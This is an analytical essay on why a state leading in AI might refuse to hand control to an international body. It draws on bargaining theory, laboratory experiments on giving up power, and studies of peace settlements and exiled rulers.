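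In Fearon's model, a jump leads to war only if one side would rather fight than live with the current division forever. If neither would, the current division stays in place. For AI, that would mean the leader keeps control and the race continues.

Smaller steps do not necessarily remove the jump. For example, any six of the nine founding members could use Forethought's split encryption key. If the United States handed out the parts one at a time, its partners would have no access after the first five and full access after the sixth. Fearon also shows that if concessions have a minimum size, however small, sufficiently patient states will refuse to make even the smallest one.

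AI may well have such jumps. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare an AI race to the race for the first nuclear weapon, in which almost having a weapon was worth little. They think AI is a mixed case, because ordinary advances bring immediate benefits but a later breakthrough might change the balance abruptly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models races to AGI and finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage unstable. A staged handover could therefore go smoothly for years and become dangerous near the end.

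### What stages can and cannot do

Handing over in stages does not by itself make the final promise credible. In the earlier example, the leader's fallback at the end would be 34 whether the handover took a day or a decade. Years of good behaviour by the body before then would be weak evidence of how it would act afterwards, because during those years the leader could still have stopped the handover.

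A leader that understands this will want to stop before the point of no return. *Power sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* makes a similar argument about civil wars. Because governments tend to have the electoral and military advantage after a settlement, rebel leaders have a reason to abandon it before they give up their capacity for violence. The stages of the Baruch Plan raised the same question of who would be exposed and when.

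Handing over in stages can still help the others pay the leader. In the example, they needed to pay 36 in advance but had only 30. If the early stages produced gains of at least 6 while the leader could still refuse to continue, the others could use those gains to pay the rest. The leader would then be paid in full before the last stage and would not need to believe any promise about what came later. This works best if cooperation produces benefits early, for example because both sides can immediately spend less on racing.

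### Bargaining over power itself

If the problem is the recipient's future strength, the two sides could negotiate over that strength directly. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state does not reassure its rivals by giving up some of the power it is about to gain.

He starts with two states that divide a territory in each of two periods. With the same discount factor and cost of war as before, a rising state that has a 0.3 chance of winning a war now can reach a chance of about 0.65 without provoking one. If its chance would rise to 0.7, no division of the territory in the first period would satisfy the declining state.

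Chadefaux then lets the states bargain over military resources as well as territory. The rising state can now give up enough weapons to keep its later chance at 0.65. He proves that war never occurs in this version, however large or fast the original shift would have been. One of his historical examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the navies of five powers when the American fleet was on course to overtake Britain's. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

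In a handover, the recipient is the rising side, so the equivalent remedy is to give it less power or limit what it can build. Chadefaux describes several conditions in which this remedy can fail, and most could apply to AI.

The first version of his remedy assumes that weapons are useful only for fighting. Advanced AI would be a source of both wealth and power, so a recipient that limited its power would also give up some of the wealth that made the handover worthwhile. When one resource provides both, Chadefaux finds that war can occur if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state wants large concessions now to make up for its later weakness, and an impatient rival won't make them. A treaty body of elected governments might be impatient in this way.

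Limiting the recipient's power could also weaken it against others. In Chadefaux's three-player example, a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes easier for another to exploit, so it may prefer to fight the first neighbour instead. An international AI body that limited its computing power to reassure the United States might be unable to stop a secret project elsewhere.

Chadefaux notes that some kinds of power, such as knowledge and experience, are also hard to limit by agreement, though he thinks they matter mostly in combination with material resources. This is somewhat reassuring for AI, because engineers need chips to use what they know. He also notes that a new government may abandon the schedule of reductions its predecessor agreed to, so limits on power do not remove the problem of a change of type.

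### Sharing profits is not sharing power

Scholars of dictatorship study much the same problem in rulers who promise to share power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish real power sharing from what they call a pure spoils transfer. An arrangement shares power only if, as well as providing benefits, it ensures that breaking the promise would hurt the ruler. In many oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no means of stopping the ruler from taking those jobs away.

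By this standard, a promise to pay the former leader a fixed share of AI profits would be a spoils transfer. Giving the leader a right to set the agenda for the recipient's decisions might be power sharing, but only if the recipient could not easily cancel that right. Meng and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which weak institutions cannot guarantee the influence that a ruler promises to grant through them. A new international body would probably have weak institutions at first, when the leader would have to decide whether to trust it.

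If institutions are too weak, the weaker party needs some means of coercion. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. This suggests that in a handover, the former leader should keep some of its own people in the data centres as well as on the board.

### The threat to start racing again

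Stafford and Trager's model shows how a threat of this kind could support an agreement about AI. In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge, and one is ahead. Research may lead to a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The first state to pass an unknown threshold reaches transformative AI, which brings it a lasting benefit and does the other lasting harm.

In one theoretical agreement between the leader and the laggard in a research race, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard remains close enough to be a serious competitor.

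Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. Under a payment deal, the laggard eventually falls so far behind that the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and would start racing before that point. The leader expects that too and would stop paying even earlier. Repeating this reasoning, both sides conclude that the deal will never begin. But for some parameter values in the model, only payments work.

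Such an agreement often holds only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing. They see a similar pattern in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that gave up the option of building weapons. Some of those states were close enough to a bomb for the nuclear powers to take their demands seriously.

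In this model the leader never hands over control, and the laggard depends on a promise. After a handover, the former leader would be the laggard, and the recipient would have to keep sharing recent models and methods with it. The former leader's equivalent threat would be to leave the agreement and train a competing frontier model. To do that, it would need engineers, enough chips on its own territory, and fairly recent model weights.

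It would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for two countries that have both paused AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other will restart only if the control it expects to recover is worth more than the cost of development and the extra risk of catastrophe. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the benefit is 1.2 and the cost is 0.8, so the threat is credible.

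A former leader might not pass the same test. Gan assumes that each country would get half of the control in a renewed race. If a former leader expected only a quarter, the benefit of restarting would fall to 0.6 and it would be better off not restarting. The threat to take control back also becomes less credible as racing becomes more dangerous, even though the same danger makes a leader willing to hand over control. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if both countries race. At 60%, with his other numbers unchanged, the benefit would be 0.8 and the cost 1.0.

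The threat may also weaken over time. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, because it no longer has new advances to copy. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. In his main example, monitoring is worth its cost only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, so the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about month 32. A former leader could lose its threat even faster, since the recipient would not have to pause.

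In Stafford and Trager's model, even a successful sharing agreement ends when the leader makes the discovery that takes it over the threshold, which it does not share. The laggard accepts this because it would probably have lost the race anyway. A leader that handed over its advantage would become the laggard, but it would have given up a race it might have won, in return for protection that could run out just as AI became decisive.

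### The power to block

A former leader could instead keep the power to block later decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules, such as a ban on training certain models. The chips would accept new rules only if all, or most, of the participating states had signed them. A state whose signature was necessary could block new rules, so it would keep some say over AI even if it no longer owned the most powerful systems.

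Such a veto could protect a former leader, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might also abuse it by secretly finding a way around the rules and then withholding its signature, so that everybody else remained bound. They suggest that agreements based on verification alone, which states can leave at any time, would probably be more stable because the others could respond to cheating immediately. The exception is if even a brief violation could be decisive, perhaps within hours, which they did not find very plausible when they wrote.

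This ambiguity affects almost anything the leader might keep. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) models a ruler who can guarantee the opposition a permanent share of the spoils only by also improving its chances in a revolt. If sharing power would strengthen the opposition enough, the ruler would rather face a revolt now than bargain from a weaker position later. In Chad, for example, a 1979 agreement divided the main offices among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and had won by 1982.

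A recipient might object in the same way to a former leader keeping large data centres. The leader could say it needed them as insurance, but it could also use them to take back control. The most useful retained power is therefore better for defence than for attack. A switch that disables the recipient's chips comes closer to this than a private stock of chips, provided that using it does not leave the former leader as the only one with working AI.

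### How much the leader would have to keep

Any power the leader keeps makes the handover less complete and probably reduces the joint gain. The earlier example shows when a compromise is still possible. The leader starts with 70 out of 100, and a complete handover would raise the total to 130. Suppose the leader keeps enough power to have a given chance of winning a contest, and that fighting it would reduce the leader's payoff by 5. Suppose also that the recipient gives the leader no more than it could expect to get from that contest. The table shows how much of the joint gain of 30 must remain for the leader to be no worse off than before the handover.

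| Leader's chance of winning after the handover | Total needed | Part of the gain of 30 that must survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 107 | 7 |
| 0.65 | 115 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 125 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 136 | 36, which is impossible |

Keeping control corresponds to a chance of 0.75, because 0.75 × 100 − 5 = 70, and a complete handover lowers the chance to 0.3. If the gain grew in proportion to the power transferred, it would be only about 7 when the leader's chance had fallen to 0.65, less than half of the 15 the leader needs at that point. No other point on that path would work either, so the leader would refuse to start.

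A compromise exists if most of the gain comes early. Suppose inspections and joint control of some data centres were enough to end the race, producing a gain of 20 while the leader still had a 0.65 chance of winning. The leader's fallback would be worth 0.65 × 120 − 5 = 73, leaving up to 47 for the others. Both sides would be better off than before, and the leader would not have to trust anyone.

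Whether AI is like this depends on what the handover is for. If two countries mainly want to stop racing each other, each might keep its own chips and engineers and still get much of the benefit. This is harder if the body is supposed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, because the former leader's best protection against the body would be the ability to build it quickly, which is one of the dangers the body exists to prevent.

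## Laboratory experiments on giving up power in return for a promise

Several economists and political scientists have studied commitment problems by having people play games for money, in which the experimenter can make a promise binding. The game closest to a handover is in *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014), where Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas turned Acemoglu's model of a ruler and his citizens into a game for two people. In ten sessions at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, 160 students played it. The instructions called the roles player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned politics.

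### A ruler who can sell power

The citizen has an income of 0.5 points and can earn up to 2 more by working. Leisure is worth up to 0.5 points to the citizen, and the ruler cannot tax it. If *e* is the citizen's effort, from 0 to 1, income is 0.5 + 2*e* and leisure is worth (1 − *e*²)/2. The ruler and citizen together therefore get 2.5 points if the citizen works as hard as possible, but only 1 if the citizen does nothing.

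At the start of each round, the citizen promises the ruler a payment for giving up the power to tax. The ruler can accept, or can keep power and promise to limit the tax. The citizen then decides how hard to work. If the ruler has kept power and the ruler's promise is not binding, the ruler can now set a new tax and take the citizen's whole income. If the ruler has given up power and the citizen's promise is not binding, the citizen can pay nothing.

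Galiani and colleagues randomly assigned the students to four treatments, which differed only in whose promises were binding. Twenty rulers played each treatment for four paid rounds, making 80 decisions per treatment. If everyone were selfish and expected others to be selfish, rulers would never give up power in the first three treatments and always give it up in the fourth.

| Whose promise binds | Rulers who gave up power | Predicted total payoff | Actual total payoff |
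|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 10% | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| The ruler's, with probability 0.25 | 3.8% | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| The ruler's, with probability 0.75 | 2.5% | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| The citizen's, always | 51% | 2.50 | 2.01 |

When the citizen's promise to pay was binding, rulers were five times as likely to give up power as when nobody's promise was binding, and pairs earned a third more on average. When a ruler gave up power for a guaranteed payment, the pair earned 2.49 of the possible 2.5 points.

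The students also cooperated more than predicted when nobody could make a binding promise. In eight of the 80 cases, the ruler gave up power. The citizens in those pairs had promised 1.62 points on average but gave 0.59, little more than a third. They could have given nothing, so some of them must have felt an obligation or wanted to reward the ruler's trust. But the former rulers got less than the 0.98 points that rulers earned by keeping power, though with only eight cases this difference could be due to chance.

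Most of the extra cooperation came from citizens who worked harder than was in their own interest. They gained little from it, since their taxable income averaged about 1.01 points and the rulers took nearly all of it.

### Refusing a payment that was certain to come

In the fourth treatment, rulers kept power in 39 of the 80 cases even though the computer would have enforced the citizen's promise. Unless the rulers doubted the experimenter's guarantee, fear of a broken promise cannot explain these refusals, so people evidently have other reasons to keep power.

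One reason was the size of the offer. The rulers who refused had been offered 0.74 points on average, compared with 1.19 for those who accepted. Rulers who kept power in this treatment earned 1.02 on average, so on average they were right to refuse. In theory, even 0.74 is a good offer, since a ruler who keeps power should get only 0.5 from a citizen who refuses to work, but the real citizens did some work.

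Some rulers may also have wanted to punish a stingy citizen, as Galiani and colleagues suggest. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People often reject low offers even so. These rulers lost little by punishing citizens, who ended up with only 0.49 points after a refusal, compared with 1.30 after a handover.

The 39 refusals therefore shouldn't all be counted as greed, since an offer of 0.74 out of 2.5 is not obviously fair. The rulers who sold their power got nearly half of the total, which suggests that many people will give up power for a nearly equal split. But offers varied a lot, and some rulers probably turned down more than they could expect to earn by keeping power.

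Confusion could also explain some of the refusals, but the rulers who kept power in this treatment had scored slightly higher on a quiz about the rules than those who gave it up. Risk aversion is a less convincing explanation. Selling power brought a known payment, while the income from keeping it depended on how hard the citizen chose to work, so a cautious ruler had a reason to sell. Caution would favour keeping power only if the ruler did not fully trust the guarantee.

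The experiment probably understates how much fear matters, because citizens offered less when they knew they would have to pay. Their promises averaged 0.97 points in the fourth treatment, compared with 1.47 in the first, where promises weren't binding (leaving out one participant who entered enormous numbers). Rulers in the first treatment therefore mostly turned down better terms than those that half the rulers in the fourth accepted. Most of them would probably have accepted 1.47 if it had been certain, so they seem to have refused out of fear. A leader in AI who demands a stronger guarantee may also get a lower offer.

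### Guarantees that work some of the time

A guarantee that worked one time in four barely raised the total payoff. Galiani and colleagues predicted an increase of 0.88 points over having no guarantee, but the actual increase was 0.02. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 0.3 points.

The students may not have understood how to respond to such a weak guarantee. One quiz question asked how hard a citizen should work if the ruler's promise had a 25% chance of being binding. Only about 27% answered correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Diplomats presumably understand their treaties better, but they rarely know the probability that a guarantee will work.

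When the ruler's promise was binding three times in four, cooperation rose by 0.44 points over the first treatment. It still fell well short of the prediction, even though the rulers promised lower taxes than predicted, averaging 1.42 points. A citizen who worked as hard as possible would keep 1.08 points if that promise held and nothing if it failed, or 0.81 on average. A citizen who did no work was sure of 0.5. A selfish citizen who cared only about the average payoff would have worked as hard as possible, but actual effort was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

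Risk aversion is a natural explanation here, because the citizens had to work before they knew whether the promise would hold. A leader considering a handover would likewise have to act before knowing. The leader in the earlier numerical example needed a guarantee that would work at least 78% of the time, assuming it cared only about average outcomes. If governments are as cautious as these students, they would want a stronger guarantee.

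Bracht and Feltovich tested a different kind of guarantee in *Efficiency in the Trust Game* (2008), an experiment that Galiani and colleagues summarise. An investor chooses whether to invest everything or nothing, and an allocator then either splits the proceeds or keeps them all. In some treatments, allocators could first put money into escrow, which they would lose if they kept all the proceeds. A small escrow did not work as a commitment, but with a large one, investors invested, allocators shared, and the pair earned close to the maximum.

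An escrow deters cheating only if it is larger than the gain from cheating. Suppose keeping everything is worth 5 more to the allocator than sharing. An escrow of 2 still leaves a gain of 3 from cheating, while an escrow of 6 turns it into a loss of 1. In the earlier handover example, the recipient would save 46 by breaking its promise, so the escrow would have to be more than 46. The other countries hold only 30 before the handover and could not fund it by themselves.

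### When the other side is growing stronger

In most experiments on commitment problems, one player is about to become stronger and the other has to decide whether to let that happen, but nobody offers to sell power. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had 70 Harvard students play national leaders bargaining over a prize of 10 points. He found that conflict rose sharply when the stronger player could later change the deal.

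The game has two stages, and a war in either takes 2 points from each country. In the first stage the countries are equally strong, so a war would leave each with 5 − 2 = 3. In the second stage country A is stronger, and a war would leave it with 5 and country B with 1. A states its demand in the first stage, and B agrees or fights. If B agrees, A can confirm its demand in the second stage or ask for more, except under the rule that Quek calls enforcement, where the computer stopped A from changing the demand.

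In the experiment reported in Quek's dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), war broke out in 59% of games without enforcement and 20% of games with it. Without enforcement, player B agreed to the first-stage deal in 82 of 174 games, and in 93% of those player A broke its word and demanded more.

Quek also changed the rule halfway through. When he removed enforcement, the share of games that ended in war rose from 22% to 67% in a single round. When he introduced it for the other group, the share fell from 63% to 25%. In the last three of the ten rounds, war occurred in 6% of games with enforcement and 65% of games without it.

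The early wars under enforcement resemble the refusals in the Argentine experiment. In each of the first three rounds, most of these wars followed a demand that left B with only the 3 points it could also get by fighting. Such wars had nearly disappeared by the end, perhaps because the players learned that they did better by offering a little more. The Argentine rulers, however, showed no clear trend over four rounds.

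Quek found that war was about as common when players knew their opponent's cost of war (40% of games) as when they did not (39%). This fits Powell's view that a commitment problem can cause conflict even when neither side has secrets, although the missing information in this game was minor.

Refusal in Quek's game leads to war, which destroys 4 of the 10 points, yet nearly three fifths of the games without enforcement still ended in war. Refusing to hand over control on a bare promise destroys nothing directly, so such refusals should be at least as common.

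*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a similar game in which the stronger side's chance of victory shifts between two stages. It too found less conflict when the rising player could make a binding offer, but the reduction was much smaller than theory predicts. Letting players message each other also reduced conflict, as did repeatedly pairing the same two people. When fighting was very expensive, conflict almost vanished if the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage, which amounts to paying in advance.

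People usually find it easier to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other for longer. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested whether a longer future makes cooperation harder when one side is about to gain power permanently. In his game, player A proposes a division of a prize worth 1 in every round, and player B accepts or rejects it. A rejection costs each player 0.2 and leads to a lottery whose winner receives the prize in all remaining rounds. A's chance of winning the lottery is 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from then on.

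Let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round, *p*₁ and *p*₂ A's chances before and after the shift, and *c* B's cost. Fearon had shown that B should reject any first offer, even one that gives it the whole prize, if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should reject. With δ at 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so the two players should reach a deal. A longer future means A's strength hurts B for more rounds, but before the shift A has only one round's prize from which to compensate B.

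Thirty-six students played each version. They went through the full set of opponents twice, and the length of the future made no clear difference the first time. The second time, players rejected 63% of first offers when the future was long and 51% when it was short, a difference that might be due to chance. The gap was much wider for generous offers, which gave B at least 0.7 of the prize. Players rejected 61% of these when the future was long and 35% when it was short. Theory predicts 100% and zero, so the difference was in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted.

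Founders of an international AI body might want it to be permanent to make it trustworthy. But if the former leader keeps no means of resisting, a permanent body would also leave that leader living with a broken promise for longer.

### A growing or shrinking total

In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) studied how economic prospects affect rivals whose relative strength is changing. Their experiment is relevant to whether people would fight less over power when AI is making everyone richer. They recruited 296 students at Shandong University in China and put them in fixed pairs for 21 rounds. The established player's relative strength fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.2, while the rising player's rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

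In each round, the two players shared a sum equally unless one of them issued a challenge. A challenge reduced the sum by 10%, cost the challenger another 1% of it, and divided the rest according to the players' strength. A selfish player should challenge whenever their advantage is large enough to make it profitable. This is true of the established player in the first eight rounds and the rising player in the last eight, so selfish play would produce conflict in 76% of rounds.

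The sum grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in one treatment, shrank from 30,000 to 10,000 in another, and stayed at 20,000 in a third. Conflict occurred in 58% of rounds with a growing sum, 68% with a constant one and 74% with a shrinking one. In theory these rates should be the same, because strength alone determines whether a challenge is profitable. The rate with a growing sum differs statistically significantly from the rate with a shrinking sum, but not from the rate with a constant one.

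Established players accounted for much of the difference. In the eight rounds when they had the advantage, they challenged 55% of the time if the sum was growing and 78% if it was shrinking. Jiang and colleagues explain this partly by reciprocity, since an established player may hold back hoping that its rival will do the same later, when there is more to share. They also suggest that people dislike causing waste.

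Growth also made the early rounds less valuable, so the established player had less to gain from challenging then. This effect is hard to separate from that of hope. Jiang and colleagues address this by comparing established players early in the growth treatment with rising players late in the decline treatment, who faced sums of the same size. The established players challenged less often (55% compared with 86%). But the rising players were also near the end of the game, and many had earlier conflicts to avenge.

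This is some evidence against the earlier argument that general abundance makes no difference, although the players in this game could not prevent the power shift or bargain over it. The results after the shift are less encouraging for a leader in AI. Once rising players had the advantage, they challenged in 75% of rounds even when the sum was growing, so holding back early on did not guarantee good treatment later.

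Jiang and colleagues also surveyed a representative sample of 813 Americans. Respondents read one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario for the world economy and estimated the chance that tensions between the United States and China would turn into conflict within ten years. They thought conflict was significantly more likely if the economy slowed down. The survey shows that the public finds the link between growth and peace plausible, but it cannot show how either government would behave.

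### Small stakes and student players

The Argentine students earned about $22.50 each and the Harvard students about $20. In a supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek argues that such small sums may understate the commitment problem, because people would be less trusting if lives were at stake. That seems likely, but higher stakes could also make control more attractive in itself, so the experiments cannot show how fear and greed compare in a government that leads in AI.

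Quek looked for the same reasoning among real leaders in the records of Japan's top policy conferences in 1941. Before the American oil embargo that August, the conferences had discussed no specific plan to attack the United States. In September the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, warned that oil and other supplies were shrinking daily and that waiting would be very dangerous. According to a conference document, a stronger United States would only demand more if Japan made concessions. The case shows that leaders can reason this way, but Quek chose it because the shift in power was sudden and the records unusually complete, so it doesn't show how often they do.

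Students may also be less skilled at such games than people who bargain for a living. Tingley expects experienced leaders to approach the predicted behaviour sooner, and he sees no reason why a longer future would have the opposite effect on them. His students moved closer to the theory's predictions with practice.

A more serious difference is how the players got their power. In the Argentine experiment, a computer assigned players the role of ruler a few minutes before they decided whether to sell their power. They had not built anything, defeated any rivals or promised voters that they would stay ahead, and they knew they would have the same power again in the next round. People who run countries or AI companies have often spent years seeking their positions, and some probably enjoy control for its own sake, a motive the experiment is likely to understate.

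The experiment also leaves out much of what a leader might fear. A ruler who gave up power risked, at worst, receiving nothing for one round. The citizen could not punish a former ruler or shut them out of later rounds.

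## Statistical studies of rulers, rebels and elites who gave up power

Outside the laboratory, people who give up power can lose their property, their freedom or their lives. Political scientists have gathered data on fighters who disarm to end a civil war, rulers who leave office, and wealthy elites who accept democracy. The researchers cannot assign guarantees at random, so the people with the best guarantees may have been those who needed them least. Much of the debate over these studies is about that possibility.

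### Fighters who have to disarm

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, attributes the gap to disarmament. States that make peace can keep their armies, but the two sides in a civil war have to merge into one state with one army. Each side gives up the force it would need if the other attacked, before the new state has neutral police or courts. Walter therefore expects fighters to refuse peace, even on terms they like, unless an outside power protects them while they disarm.

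She tested this on 41 civil wars, counting a war as settled only if the peace lasted five years. She defined a guarantee as any outside promise to protect the two sides while they carried out the agreement, from a public pledge without troops to a force of at least 10,000. All six settlements with a guarantee lasted. Of the 35 wars without one, 33 ended in victory for one side.

That contrast is somewhat misleading, because in 24 of those 33 wars the two sides never held formal talks. Among the 17 wars with talks, all six with a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with two of the eleven without. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six wars with a guarantee would be among the eight lasting settlements would be about 1 in 440. Long and deadly wars were more likely to end in a settlement overall, but once talks had begun, a war's length and death toll no longer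 mattered, while a military stalemate still made a settlement more likely.

The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants had done most of the fighting, and Yemen's royalists had to negotiate with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. The rival parties in both countries had no standing armies to disband, so they did not have to go through a defenceless period.

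Walter's book *Committing to Peace* (2002) extends the data to 1992. It reports that 62% of negotiations produced a signed agreement, but that the two sides never carried out almost half of these agreements. The best predictors of success were an outside guarantee and specific promises of political, military or territorial power.

The more power each side kept, the less outside protection it seemed to need. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie offered the southern rebels little protection beyond his word. But the agreement gave the south its own regional government and enough tax revenue to run it, and southerners were to make up half of the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1976 agreement did not deal with the political and religious differences between the factions, and it took about 30,000 Syrian troops to back it.

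Walter also considers having the two sides disarm in stages, but she thinks this fails because an opponent only has to wait for the point of no return. A staged handover of AI might fail for the same reason. She also says that fighters may reject a plan that is 95% safe. In the earlier numerical example, a leader with a fallback of 34 needed a guarantee that worked at least 78% of the time. If a broken promise left the leader with nothing, the guarantee would have to work at least 70/80, or 87.5%, of the time. Fighters who expect to be killed if the promise is broken would presumably want more than that.

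### Whether guarantors choose the easy cases

Outside powers might offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway, which would explain their perfect record. Some of Walter's coding decisions also favour her theory. She counts a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace to a country at war, which partly builds the result into the definition. Her list of lasting settlements includes Lebanon's in 1976, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. She also treats wars where foreign troops left soon after a settlement, as in Vietnam and Laos, as having had no guarantee, though to the people who had relied on those troops it may have looked more like a failed guarantee.

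Her best answer is that rebels waited for guarantees even after the two sides had agreed on everything else, which they would have had no reason to do if guarantees made no difference. Sudan's rebels did not sign until Haile Selassie personally guaranteed their safety. In Angola, the UNITA rebels refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place.

In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna (2004) looked at 115 periods of peace after civil wars. War resumed in 39% of the cases with peacekeepers and 42% of those without. This small difference may understate the effect of peacekeeping, because Fortna found that peacekeepers who came with both sides' consent tended to go to the harder cases. They rarely went where one side had won outright, an outcome that usually leads to a stable peace, and they were less likely to go where the two sides had signed a formal treaty.

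After allowing for such differences, she found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by almost 70% in the post-Cold War period. War resumed in 43% of the post-Cold War cases without peacekeepers. As a rough illustration, a reduction of that size would lower that figure to about 16%, so peace would hold about 84% of the time. That would be enough for the leader in the example with a fallback of 34, but not for one with no fallback.

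This estimate rests on only 51 cases and a statistical model with eleven variables. Fighters who consent to peacekeepers may also want peace more than others do, in ways the data do not record. Still, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review by Walter, Fortna and Lise Howard, reports that numerous studies have found a strong link, despite what it calls "a number of well-known problems". Guarantees sometimes fail disastrously. UN peacekeepers were in Rwanda after its 1993 settlement, but genocide followed the next year.

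In Fortna's data, unarmed observers and lightly armed troops did better than missions sent to impose peace by force, though there were few missions of each type. Outsiders may therefore help partly by watching and reporting, which is easier to arrange than a credible threat. *Fostering Peace After Civil War* argues that agreements should include both terms that make a return to war more costly and terms that reduce fear, such as guarantees. Neither kind of term may be enough if one side wants to keep its promise but cannot. Maekawa, Arı and Gizelis treat these involuntary breaches as a separate problem from deliberate ones in *UN involvement and civil war peace agreement implementation*.

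Disarmed fighters most fear punishment, including massacre, and after that, exclusion from the new government. In the guaranteed settlements that Walter studied, the promise of safety mostly held through the dangerous first years, but not always much longer. Sudan's settlement counts as a success in her data, but it collapsed after eleven years.

Walter offers her theory as an alternative to explanations based on greed, and the evidence from some wars supports her. At the end, Sudan's rebels held out for a guarantee of the terms they already had rather than a larger share of power, as a fearful actor would. The 24 wars without talks are harder to interpret, because one side may have wanted everything and expected to win it.

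Wars of secession are a problem for the theory. Rebels who get their own state can keep their army, so neither side has to disarm and the main obstacle to a settlement disappears. Yet only one of the seven separatist wars in the data ended in a settlement, and in that war, in Sudan, the rebels accepted self-government instead of a separate state. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up territory because doing so would make them look weak to other enemies. They may also want to keep the land for its own sake.

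### Rulers who need somewhere to go

A ruler who steps down has to trust his successors not to jail or kill him. Exile used to solve this problem, because it put him beyond their reach. Idi Amin of Uganda settled in Saudi Arabia, and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in Hawaii. Then in October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, for crimes committed under his rule. He was the first former ruler arrested abroad for international human rights crimes.

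Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that rulers with a record of atrocities once went into exile at virtually the same rate as other rulers but are now about six times less likely to do so. Exile has become rarer overall, but Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, report that rulers without such a record still go into exile at the same rate as before.

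*The Price of Justice* (2014), an earlier draft of the study, describes the method. Krcmaric used Archigos, a dataset of who actually governed each country and what happened to them after they left office. He extended it to 2010 and recorded whether each ruler went into exile in each year from 1960. A ruler counted as culpable from the year his government began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. The analysis controlled for the intensity of any civil conflict, attempts to overthrow the ruler, democracy, and how closely the country voted with the West at the UN.

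Of the three bodies of research, this one comes closest to isolating fear. Pinochet's arrest changed what rulers who had committed atrocities might face after leaving office, without making power more enjoyable for them than for other rulers. The gap that opened between the two groups after 1998 therefore probably reflects fear of punishment. But its size does not show how much of these rulers' reluctance to leave is fear, because a ruler who would not have left on any terms looks the same in the data before and after the arrest.

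The gap could also have another cause. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), Krcmaric finds that rulers were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998. If the rulers who wanted to keep exile open stopped killing, a larger share of those who continued would be rulers who never meant to leave. The gap would then open even if no individual ruler had become more afraid. Other things also changed around then. Krcmaric notes in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) that states agreed to create the International Criminal Court in 1998, but he gives more weight to the arrest because the court has no police of its own.

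Charles Taylor's exile shows how a promise of refuge can fail. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, whose president had said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then demanded that Nigeria hand him over, and President George W. Bush refused to meet the Nigerian president until Nigeria did so. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Krcmaric points out that a former ruler has little to offer his host, so even mild pressure can outweigh the benefits of protecting him. One of Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor is an interest of its own in keeping the promise, and Nigeria had very little.

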